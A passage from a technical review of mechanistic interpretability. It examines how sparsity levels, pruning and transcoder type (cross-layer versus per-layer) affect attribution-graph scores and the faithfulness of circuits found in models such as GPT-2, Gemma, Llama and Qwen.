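Sparsity could still affect the number and narrowness of the features, as a simple example with a circle shows. Four features that point north, east, south and west can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly if two may be active at once. If only one may be active, they leave 18% of the variance unexplained. Ten evenly spaced features would reduce that to about 3%, and twenty to about 0.8%. A strict limit therefore favors splitting the circle into many narrow features when the dictionary is wide enough. The circle is the same in each case, so finding many narrow features doesn't show that the model itself uses a list of separate features.

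Something similar happens when Haiku tracks how many characters are on a line of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found ten features for this count in a dictionary of 10 million features. Each covers a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlap. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a smooth curve in a six-dimensional space. Two or three neighbouring features are active at a time, and together the ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks. The features and the curve describe the same representation. Gurnee and colleagues call the fragmentation into features a "complexity tax" on the explanation, but the features helped them find the curve. Earlier attempts without an attribution graph had made little progress.

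*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts addition algorithms such as the Clock with a "bag of heuristics", in which many partial rules combine to give the answer. Ameisen and colleagues see their work as complementary to the helix account because their features look like high- and low-precision versions of the same method.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that one mechanism can be described both as a list of discrete units and in terms of circles. They found 28 neurons at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that help compute sums. The neurons fall into separate clusters, and each cluster handles a circle with a different period. However, these units are neurons, not dictionary features.

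The same study gives an example of how a neat shape in the activations can be as misleading about the computation as a neat list of features. Llama represents the months on a circle, but to find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February, rather than moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying the internal sum from a months question into an ordinary addition prompt, which often made the model output that sum.

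For the last digit, lookup features and rotation are most likely descriptions at different levels. The case is weaker for addition as a whole, because some of Haiku's features promote numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which Ameisen and colleagues say the circles can't describe. The two accounts also come from different models, which may not add in the same way. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained to add single-token numbers can learn several strategies, and that their representations depend on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights.

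A test within one model could distinguish these possibilities. If lookup features are pieces of a circle, turning the model's representation around the circle should move activity smoothly from one feature to the next. If they are separate entries in a table, an intervention should be able to change the model's answer for 6 + 9 without affecting nearby cases such as 6 + 8. Repeating the test with dictionaries of different L0 would show whether a sparser dictionary only divides the circle into smaller pieces or leads to a different account of how the model adds.

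## How much of the computation does a circuit explain at different sparsity levels?

Attribution graphs match the model's output at any sparsity level because error nodes supply whatever the dictionary misses. Sparsity affects how much of the influence on the output runs through named features rather than starting at error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues introduced two measures of this, the replacement score and the completeness score, and a sparser dictionary usually lowers both. The size of the drop depends on the type of dictionary, how it spreads its active features over the layers, and how heavily the graph is pruned afterwards.

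### The two scores

Both scores use the total influence that guides pruning, $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$, where $A$ holds the absolute edge values, rescaled to sum to 1 at each node. The entry $B_{o,u}$ is the influence of node $u$ on the output $o$. Only tokens and error nodes have no inputs of their own. Every route traced back from the output must therefore end at one or the other, and their influences add up to 1. The replacement score is the tokens' share:

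$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{o,u}.$$

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each feature, and for the output itself, let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that does not come from error nodes. Completeness is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output, with a weight of 1 for the output:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{o,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{o,v}}.$$

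A small graph shows how they differ. It has one token, feature *a* in layer 1, feature *b* in layer 2 and an error node in each layer. The second column gives the input shares for a fairly dense dictionary, and the third gives them for a sparser one with larger errors.

| | Denser dictionary | Sparser dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Input to *a* from the token | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Input to *b* from *a* | 0.8 | 0.6 |
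| Input to *b* from the layer-1 error | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Input to the output from *a* | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Input to the output from *b* | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Input to the output from the layer-2 error | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Replacement score | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Completeness score | 0.86 | 0.70 |

With the denser dictionary, the token reaches the output through *a* alone (0.3) and through *a* and then *b* (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4), so the replacement score is 0.70. The other 0.30 comes from the error nodes. Completeness is the weighted average of the share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes. The shares are 0.8 for the output, 0.8 for *b* and 1 for *a*, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.7, so completeness is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 2.2 = 0.86. With the sparser dictionary, the replacement score is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.44, and completeness is (0.6 + 0.24 + 0.44) / 1.84 = 0.70.

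The replacement score falls further than completeness because errors compound along a path. Suppose every node in a chain gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from an error node. Completeness is then 0.90 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is 0.90 after one link, 0.73 after three and 0.59 after five. A graph can therefore have a replacement score of 0.59 even when features explain 90% of the input to every node.

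A dictionary with shorter routes therefore also gets a higher replacement score, even if its errors are no smaller. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features, on their 18-layer model. For the text "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the replacement scores were 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for the per-layer ones. The completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. On a different prompt, the average route from token to output had 2.3 links with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If each link keeps the share given by the completeness score, routes of those lengths would give replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40. This rough calculation combines two prompts, but it suggests that most of the cross-layer advantage here came from shorter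 routes. Shorter routes are an improvement only if the model doesn't take the steps they leave out.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B "at low sparsity levels". That phrase could mean that few features were active or that the limit on active features was loose. The dictionaries explained 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, so completeness can be high even when the dictionaries miss a substantial part of those outputs.

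### Sweeps on GPT-2 and Llama

The broadest comparison of sparsity levels comes from a 2025 collaboration between Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained several kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small at a range of sparsity levels, using 100 million tokens for each. They then plotted replacement score against L0, using unpruned graphs from 260 prompts. To keep the total number of parameters roughly equal, they gave the cross-layer transcoders 32,768 features per layer and the per-layer transcoders 131,072, because a cross-layer transcoder needs many more decoder matrices.

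Cross-layer transcoders scored higher than per-layer transcoders, though not dramatically, with up to a few hundred active features per token, the range that matters most for circuits. The activation function mattered less. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK were all reasonable, and JumpReLU did best for cross-layer transcoders but needed more tuning. The results for Llama 3.2 1B were similar.

Within one type of dictionary, lower reconstruction error was associated with a higher replacement score. Error falls as L0 rises, so a less sparse dictionary generally gives a graph that explains more of the computation. The relationship was less reliable between types, and two cases show why reconstruction error can't be used in place of the score.

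Skip transcoders add a linear map from the MLP's input straight to its output. The map has no sparsity limit, so it lowers the reconstruction error without adding active features. But in GPT-2, skip transcoders generally had lower replacement scores than ordinary transcoders, except when the dictionary was very sparse. The input to an MLP already contains errors from earlier layers, and the linear map passes them on. Everything the map gets right improves the reconstruction error, while the replacement score improves only with the part that doesn't start at an error node. In Llama, the map still helped overall, although the replacement score was again lower than expected given the reconstruction error.

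In the second case, Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a skip transcoder for GPT-2 so that the model would make the same predictions with every MLP replaced and no error nodes to correct it. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while FVU barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23. By this most direct test, the fine-tuned dictionary was clearly a better substitute for the MLPs, but its replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. That is a small drop in one experiment, and the researchers think that giving more weight to reconstruction might have prevented it.

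### Sparse in training or pruned afterwards?

A small graph can come from training a dictionary with a low L0, or from training one with a higher L0 and pruning more of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two by training ReLU cross-layer transcoders at several sparsity levels and pruning their graphs at several thresholds. When they pruned a feature, they added its output to the error node at the same layer and token, so a pruned feature lowered the score in the same way as a feature missing from the dictionary.

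For a given final graph size, pruning the graph of a less sparse dictionary scored better than using the unpruned graph of a very sparse one, but too much pruning lowered the score. The group estimates that L0 in training should be about 5 to 10 times the final number of features per token. For a graph with 20 features per token, that means training at an L0 of about 100 to 200. Ameisen and colleagues' settings for the 18-layer model are at the upper end of the 5 to 10 range, with an L0 of 88 and pruning that typically removes about nine nodes in ten.

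The likely reason is that training selects the features that do most to reconstruct the MLP outputs, regardless of how the model later uses those outputs, while pruning keeps the features that influence one particular answer. On the word "Jordan", a very sparse dictionary might use all its active features for the name, the country and the style of the text, and leave out a weak "basketball" feature that decides the answer. A dictionary that allows more active features could include that feature, and pruning could then remove the others. Very heavy pruning probably fails because many nodes with small individual effects can have a large combined effect, as happened when pruning deleted all six parts of a split feature.

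This advice fits the earlier evidence that a low L0 in training can mix features together, while pruning hides features without changing their directions. But the factor of 5 to 10 is an estimate from small models, based only on the replacement score and not on checks of which graphs described the model correctly.

Ameisen and colleagues give an idea of how much less a graph explains after pruning. They pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four thresholds and counted the pruned nodes as errors.

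| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes in this table lowers the completeness score by 0.04, while removing the next 82 lowers it by 0.13. The same dictionary can therefore score 0.87 or 0.58 on the same prompt, depending on how many nodes are pruned. A comparison of L0 levels has to use either unpruned graphs or graphs of equal size.

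### Sharing the budget between layers

Two transcoders for a whole model can have the same total L0 but divide it very differently among the layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this division matters by training four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. Each had 32,768 features per layer and a target of 360 active features per token.

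The simplest version, Per-Layer TopK, keeps 10 features in every layer. Cross-Layer TopK ranks the features of all 36 layers together and keeps the top 360. It multiplies each feature's activation by the overall length of what the feature writes to all the layers it reaches, which measures the size of its total contribution. Cross-Layer BatchTopK also shares the budget between tokens, but its fixed thresholds after training were too high, which left only 289 active features. JumpReLU uses a penalty to push L0 towards 360, but its effect weakens near the target, and L0 stopped falling at 452.

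Giving every layer the same number of active features works poorly for this model. Under Per-Layer TopK, which does this, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 5–12% in the first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK, which lets the number vary between layers, used about 14 features in layer 16 and fewer than one, on average, in the last layer, which features from earlier layers can also help to reconstruct. Compared with Per-Layer TopK, it improved reconstruction in 27 layers and made it worse in the last nine.

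Zhuo and colleagues then built graphs for 100 prompts on which the model's prediction was correct but not trivial.

| Method | L0 | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

Sharing the budget between layers raised the replacement score by 0.04 at the same L0, although it lowered FVU by only slightly more than half a percentage point. FVU is an unweighted average over layers, so it may not reflect the benefit of shifting budget from easy layers to hard ones. The best and worst completeness scores differ by only 0.013, as expected from the chain example.

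JumpReLU has by far the worst FVU but comes second on replacement. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active features, compared with 360 for two of the other methods, which give influence more routes through the graph. This is plausible because the formula uses absolute values, so extra features that partly cancel one another can raise the score even if they don't improve the reconstruction. Suppose a node receives 3 from one feature and 1 from an error node, so that features account for 75% of its input. If two features contribute 5 and −2 instead, their total is still 3, but their absolute values add up to 7, and the features' share rises to 7/8, or 88%.

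Something besides L0 must also affect the replacement score. Cross-Layer BatchTopK has fewer active features and a higher FVU than Per-Layer TopK, yet their replacement scores are within 0.001 of each other. Per-Layer TopK is the only one of the four that can't move features to the layers where they are most useful, and it has the lowest replacement score despite the second-best FVU. JumpReLU may therefore benefit from being able to divide features between layers as well as from its higher L0. A JumpReLU dictionary with 360 active features would help separate the two effects. Dead features also complicate the comparison, because 41% of JumpReLU's features had stopped activating by the end of training, compared with about 3% for the TopK methods.

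The same study separates the effects of width and L0 on reconstruction more cleanly than the Haiku dictionaries could. Zhuo and colleagues varied the number of features per layer, $m$, from 8,192 to 32,768 with 10 active per layer, and then the number active per layer, $k$, from 5 to 20 at the largest width. They found

$$\mathrm{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}.$$

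Doubling the width lowers FVU by about 11% of its value, and doubling $k$ lowers it by about 9%. Starting from 27% at $k = 10$, the second formula gives about 30% at $k = 5$ and 25% at $k = 20$, so a fourfold increase in L0 lowers FVU by only about five percentage points. These formulas don't predict the replacement score, and the JumpReLU result is a good reason not to use them for that.

### One graph, nine circuits

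Even with a fixed dictionary and prompt, researchers must choose how to prune the attribution graph. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) measured how much this choice matters, using 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. Each prompt's attribution graph was pruned with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. One combination might keep few nodes but most of the edges between them, while another might keep many nodes but few of the edges.

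The resulting circuits had an average pairwise overlap of 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either). Two circuits with 300 edges each would have an overlap of 0.33 if they shared 150. The overlap is low partly because Parekh deliberately varied the thresholds in different directions. If each circuit had contained the next smaller one, the edges common to all of them would just be the smallest circuit. Settings closer to the defaults would probably produce more similar graphs. Even so, a low overlap between circuits from two dictionaries doesn't show that sparsity caused the difference unless the pruning was the same.

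Parekh's remedy is to keep only the edges that survive under every setting. This "consensus" circuit was about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that survived under at least one setting. It kept 81% of the total absolute edge weight of the full graph for Gemma and 89% for Llama. These percentages add up individual edges without checking whether they form routes from the tokens to the output, so they aren't replacement scores. Choosing the best single setting for each prompt would have kept more weight than the consensus on 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts, but nobody would know that setting in advance.

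To test whether the consensus circuits had a causal role, Parekh took pairs of prompts with different answers. He copied the activations of the circuit's nodes from one prompt into the model's run on the other and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer.

| Nodes copied | Average shift towards the other answer |
|---|---|
| All nodes that survive under any setting | 34.2 |
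| Consensus circuit | 19.4 |
| Equal number of random nodes | 6.8 |
| Equal number of nodes with similar influence | 1.6 |

The consensus nodes produced 57% of the shift that all the nodes produced, far more than either control group, so they clearly carry information about the answer. However, the test covered only 20 short factual prompts. A more basic limitation is that Parekh selects *edges* for their stability but the test copies *nodes*, so it would give the same result even if the connections between the right nodes were wrong. Oddly, nodes matched for influence did worse than random ones, although influence should help to predict which nodes matter.

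Agreement between pruning settings doesn't rule out faults in the dictionary. All nine circuits use the same features, so an edge that exists only because of absorption can survive in all of them. Parekh didn't vary L0, and detecting such an edge with his method would require graphs from several dictionaries.

### Few active features, many interactions

L0 limits the number of possible edges in a graph but doesn't determine how many of them matter. If 10 features are active on a token in each of two layers, at most 100 pairs can interact, and with 100 in each layer, the limit is 10,000. The number of important interactions depends on how well the features in one layer match those in the next. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so one feature in one layer's dictionary can be split into five in the next, which turns one connection into five.

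In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) devised a measure of this "interaction sparsity". They rank the connections between two SAEs by importance, keep only the top $n$, and compute the KL divergence between the predictions of the reduced circuit and those of the original model. They repeat this for many values of $n$ and take the area under the curve. A low score means a few connections are enough to closely match the original model's predictions. They mostly tested it on a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare, using TopK SAEs with 512 features, 10 of them active per token.

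Their clearest results are for Jacobian SAEs, which are TopK SAEs with an added penalty on how strongly features in one SAE affect features in the next. A stronger penalty changes these interactions but not the limit on active features. In a version of the score that largely removes the effect of reconstruction error, the value for the third layer's MLP differed elevenfold at the same number of active features, from about 103,000 without the penalty to 9,500 with the strongest one.

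That improvement came with a much worse main score, which also reflects reconstruction error and rose from 157,000 to 403,000 for the same SAEs. When Fillingham and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each layer, Jacobian SAEs beat ordinary ones by only 8.5% overall and did worse in the first and last layers. A dictionary can do well on any two of few interactions, few active features and good reconstruction, and still do badly on the third.

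The group's own design, the Staircase SAE, lets each layer reuse the features of earlier layers. On GPT-2 small, it scored 39% better than ordinary TopK SAEs on interaction sparsity when the score was divided by the number of possible connections, but 23% worse without that division. The results differ because reuse greatly increases the number of possible connections. The undivided score seems more relevant to someone reading a circuit, who has to follow the connections that are actually there.

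These experiments measure connections between SAEs rather than edges in attribution graphs, and the main model is very small. But the distinction between having few nodes and having few edges should also hold for transcoders. A low L0 keeps the number of nodes small, but the graph can still be densely connected.

### High scores from wrong features

Both scores depend on how much influence passes through features, whether or not those features are correct. The dictionary in which "short" absorbed the S direction would have a replacement score of 1, the same as a dictionary with correct features, because both reconstruct perfectly. On a plot of replacement score against L0, the dictionary with absorption would look better because its L0 is lower.

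Blended features could mislead in the same way. When L0 is too low, they can have smaller errors than the true features, and smaller errors usually mean a higher score. Choosing dictionaries by replacement score at a fixed low L0 may therefore favor them. Nobody seems to have tested this in a model with known features, where it would be fairly easy to check.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that a graph can score a perfect 1.0 without a dictionary if every MLP neuron is a node, because nothing is left for the error nodes. Such a graph would be enormous and hard to read, so it is more useful to compare neurons with transcoders at equal L0, keeping only the most active neurons. On Gemma 3 4B, with about 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders (public dictionaries from Google DeepMind) had higher replacement scores than the neurons.

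The ranking reversed when the paper tested mechanism by comparing Jacobians, which describe how small changes in a layer's input would change its output. In late layers, the most active neurons matched the real MLP's Jacobian better than the transcoder did. In layer 22, the transcoder's similarity to the MLP was about 0.3, and nearly all of that came from features that closely copied a single neuron. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. They improved the reconstruction and could carry influence in a graph, but they captured little of how the layer responds to change. The test covers only very small changes at one layer at a time, so it can't determine which graph is more faithful overall.

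Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might compute a different function from the model's and fail on unusual inputs. In their own measurements, replacement scores were only loosely related to faithfulness. Cross-layer transcoders had much better scores than per-layer ones, but in the disturbance tests described earlier, both types matched the direction of the effects in the real model about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had the smaller error one layer after the disturbance, though their errors then grew slightly faster. Wider dictionaries also had better scores, but the widest ones seemed to agree slightly less well with the model when disturbed.

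## Can the pressure for sparsity hide steps that the model performs?

The routes in a cross-layer transcoder's graphs can be shorter because the transcoder has merged several copies of one feature or because it has left out a step that the model takes. Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the usual sparsity penalties reward leaving steps out. They demonstrate this in a tiny model they built by hand. Their evidence from language models is less direct, and it compares types of transcoder, not sparsity levels.

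### Shared work or separate steps

The case for letting a feature write to many layers rests on cross-layer superposition, an idea from *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024). Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so two neighbouring layers work almost like two halves of one wide layer, except that the later one can also read what the earlier one wrote. A model with more layers than a task needs could therefore compute one feature across several of them. Per-layer dictionaries would then find several features where the model has only one.

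Features can also stay in the residual stream long after the model has computed them. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, two features combine to form a third over two layers, and all three persist. Separate SAEs for each layer would find 13 features, while an ideal cross-layer dictionary would find three. Ameisen and colleagues give a reason a model might keep rewriting the same feature. In many models, the residual stream's vector grows exponentially longer from layer to layer, so later layers have to amplify old information to keep it from becoming too small relative to new contributions.

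Merging copies is harder to justify when a later layer turns an early layer's result into something else. The Copenhagen prompt described earlier may involve both copying and this kind of transformation. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. This exchange doesn't appear in the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the model works this way, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

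Lange and colleagues propose testing such cases causally by stopping the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote. The behaviour should break if the later layer transforms an intermediate result, but survive if both layers simply contribute to the same feature. They also suggest checking whether the two layers write along different directions. This is a weaker clue, because Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues found that the writing direction of a cross-layer feature often changes considerably between layers, even where the feature remains strong.

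### Why a shortcut costs so little

Suppose the model uses A to compute B, and a later layer uses B to compute C. A cross-layer transcoder could have a feature for each of the three. But if the input that activates A is enough to predict B and C, the feature for A can write all three results at the appropriate layers, and L0 falls from 3 to 1. A TopK transcoder doesn't penalize the extra writing, because it limits how many features are active, not how many layers they write to.

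Ameisen and colleagues' penalty does charge something for it, because it depends on the length of a feature's writing vectors. It joins the vectors for all layers end to end and takes the length of the result. If a feature writes a vector of length $r$ to each of $N$ layers, the joint length and the sum of the separate lengths are

$$\sqrt{\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} r^2} = r\sqrt{N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} r = rN.$$

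Writing to nine layers therefore multiplies the sum of separate lengths by nine, but the joint length only by three. The hyperbolic tangent in the penalty reduces this threefold increase further. The table gives the penalty when $\lambda$, $c$, $r$ and the activation are all 1.

| Layers written to | One feature, joint length | One feature, summed lengths | A separate feature for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
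| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 3.05 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.85 |

A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same thing, but a sparsity penalty applies only to active features. A lookup table with thousands of entries can have a very low L0 if only one entry is active at a time. Training should therefore favor shortcuts most when the dictionary is wide and the limit on activity is strict.

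### A two-step circuit learned in one step

To test the argument, Lange and colleagues needed a model whose steps they knew. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer computes

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

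and the second layer combines them into the answer:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If *a* and *c* are 1 and *b* and *d* are −1, then *e* and *g* are 1, *f* and *h* are 0, and *i* is 1. If *d* changes to 1, *g* and *i* fall to 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the values don't overlap.

The researchers trained JumpReLU cross-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer and sparsity penalties of several strengths. Reconstruction remained perfect even at an average L0 of about 1 per layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty and enough features, the transcoder stopped using second-layer features, and first-layer features wrote the second layer's output directly.

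One transcoder examined in detail had an L0 of 2 across both layers. It used eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the answer. The other four detected when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the values belonging to it. A per-layer transcoder with the same L0 recovered the missing step. Its second-layer features read only from *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, and were active only when the answer was true.

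A lookup table can be sparser than the real algorithm, as a count of active features shows. If a bias vector supplies the output for the four inputs on which both XORs are false, a direct copy of the model needs five features, *e* to *i*, each active on a quarter of the inputs, for an L0 of 1.25. A table with one first-layer feature for each of the other 12 inputs has an L0 of 12/16, or 0.75. Because the researchers standardised the outputs, a transcoder without a bias vector would need an active feature on every input, and the L0 would be 2.25 for the copy and 1 for the table. In either case, the trained transcoder's L0 was well above that of the sparsest table, so the count explains why a penalty can favour skipping the step, but not why training arrived at this particular solution.

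As with absorption, the replacement score is a perfect 1, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. But suppose a researcher takes the first input above and sets *e* to 0 after the first layer. In the model, *i* falls to 0. In the cross-layer transcoder, *i* stays at 1, because the feature that writes it has already read *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and nothing in the second layer reads *e*.

Steering with the transcoder's own features could also miss the hidden step. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such experiments are almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the researcher writes the feature's contributions into the later layers by hand. Adding those contributions at every layer can also count the same effect twice. In the XOR model, adding a feature that writes *e* = 1, *g* = 1 and *i* = 1 would make the real second layer compute another 1 for *i*, for a total of 2. The group avoids this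 by fixing the MLP outputs at values computed in advance, but that also overwrites the disputed step, in which the model would compute something from *e* and *g*.

### Does it matter if the answers are right?

One commenter on the study asked whether it matters that the transcoder uses only one step, since a single-layer network could compute this function. Lange and colleagues replied that the model has two steps and that a transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task. Another commenter argued that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it makes wrong predictions in new situations, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1.

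A simple calculation suggests that such a test would work here. If *a* is 0.5, *b* and *d* are −1 and *c* is 1, the model gives *i* = 0.5. An idealised table feature for the nearest of the 16 inputs would give either 0.875 or 0, depending on its threshold. The researchers argue that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, because two ways of multiplying, such as repeated addition and the method taught in school, agree on every pair of numbers. In practice the two standards are close, because people use circuits to predict what will happen when they change something inside a model. Setting *e* to 0, for example, gives the second layer unfamiliar values even when the network's input is ordinary.

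The size of the example is a more serious limitation. A table of sixteen possible inputs fits easily into 32 features, but a table for 20 independent yes-or-no variables would need about a million entries. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be impossible in larger models, which could force a transcoder to learn the intermediate steps. But the words in a text depend on one another, and some passages recur often, so a table entry for one of those passages could save a lot of activity.

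### Memorising a repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note on preliminary experiments, shows this happening in an ordinary transcoder for a single layer. The model computes the absolute value of each of its inputs with two ReLU neurons:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

The transcoder learned almost exactly these features on random data, where each $x_i$ was either 0 or between −1 and 1. Olah then replaced a fraction of the data with one fixed input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The model processes $p$ like any other input, but when $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it. The features for the first three coordinates also shifted so that they were no longer active on $p$.

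The memorising dictionary uses one active feature on $p$ instead of the three that the correct dictionary needs. At a repetition rate of 5%, memorising therefore lowers the average L0 by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, which reduces the sparsity penalty by an amount proportional to the penalty's strength. This fits Olah's finding that memorisation depended on the repetition rate multiplied by the sparsity pressure. The experiment is more direct evidence about sparsity than any comparison of transcoder types, because it varied the penalty while keeping the type fixed.

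The memorising feature gives the right output on $p$ but responds wrongly to small changes in it. Suppose the feature adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2 and writes the result to all three outputs. On $p$, it writes (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.9, the model's outputs become (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder's become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A graph for $p$ would wrongly show every output depending on all three inputs.

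Olah notes that a transcoder for one layer can diverge from the model only to a limited extent, because it has to predict the model's actual state after a single nonlinear step. A cross-layer transcoder can diverge further, because one nonlinear step in an early feature can replace several steps in the model.

### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

If cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts in language models, early features should perform a disproportionate share of the computation. Lange and colleagues checked this by training cross-layer and per-layer JumpReLU transcoders for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens. Each transcoder had 10,000 features and an L0 of about 12 to 15 per layer. They trained the per-layer transcoders jointly, like the cross-layer ones, so that any imbalance caused by GPT-2's own activations would appear in both types.

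In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. In the per-layer transcoders, the number of active features was similar across layers, so the imbalance comes from the cross-layer transcoder's design rather than from GPT-2. The imbalance doesn't prove that the transcoder skipped steps, because later layers would also have fewer active features if early features legitimately persisted and didn't have to be copied. The pattern also isn't universal. Zhuo and colleagues' Cross-Layer TopK transcoder for Qwen used more features than average in a middle layer.

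A further comparison used attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. The researchers took two existing dictionaries, a cross-layer transcoder by Hanna and Piotrowski and the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. They ran 60 prompts, split equally between memorised passages, prompts written for the purpose and random sentences from the internet, and plotted results for 45. They then calculated how much of the positive contribution to the most likely output came from features in layers 0 to $n$:

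$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n}\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}.$$

Here $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $\ell$, and $w_e$ is the weight of edge $e$. The share grew roughly linearly from the first layer to the last with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 with the cross-layer transcoder.

Part of this difference comes from how contributions are assigned to layers. A feature is assigned to the layer it reads from, and the edges of a cross-layer feature add up what it writes at every later layer. If a layer-0 feature reproduces what the model's MLP writes in layer 20, the contribution counts towards layer 0. The share would therefore rise early even if every cross-layer feature summarised the model correctly. The jump is still surprisingly large, since it implies that features reading from the first two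 layers can account for almost the whole answer.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds a preliminary result on two open cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, the paper measures what share of its output, by squared length, goes to layers after the one it reads from, and how closely its reading direction matches that of some neuron in the layer it reads from. Features that sent a larger share of their output to later layers matched neurons less well, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. Most features without a matching neuron sent more than 80% of their output to later layers, while a distinct group of neuron-like features in late layers sent about half.

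The paper takes this as a sign that cross-layer connections may not reflect the model's computation, because in per-layer transcoders the neuron-like features were the ones that responded to small changes the way the MLP does. However, cross-layer superposition would produce the same correlation. A feature that several layers compute together would write to all of those layers, and there would be no reason for it to match any single neuron in the first of them.

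### The MIT licence

The most detailed example of the two types of transcoder giving different results involves the MIT licence, a common free software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorized. The licence lets people "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies of the software. Lange and colleagues asked how the model predicts "sell".

With per-layer transcoders, two groups of features appear in late layers at the word "or". One group promotes any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "selling". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". Together, they raise the probability of "sell" to almost 100%.

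To check whether the verb features were general, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and 20 controls. The features were active where expected on 11 of the 20 prompts and on none of the controls. Steering the features at a strength of −0.7 made Gemma continue the licence with "selling" instead of "sell". The features were also active on an invented licence, which no model could have memorised, and steering them there shifted the predictions from the present tense towards words like "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

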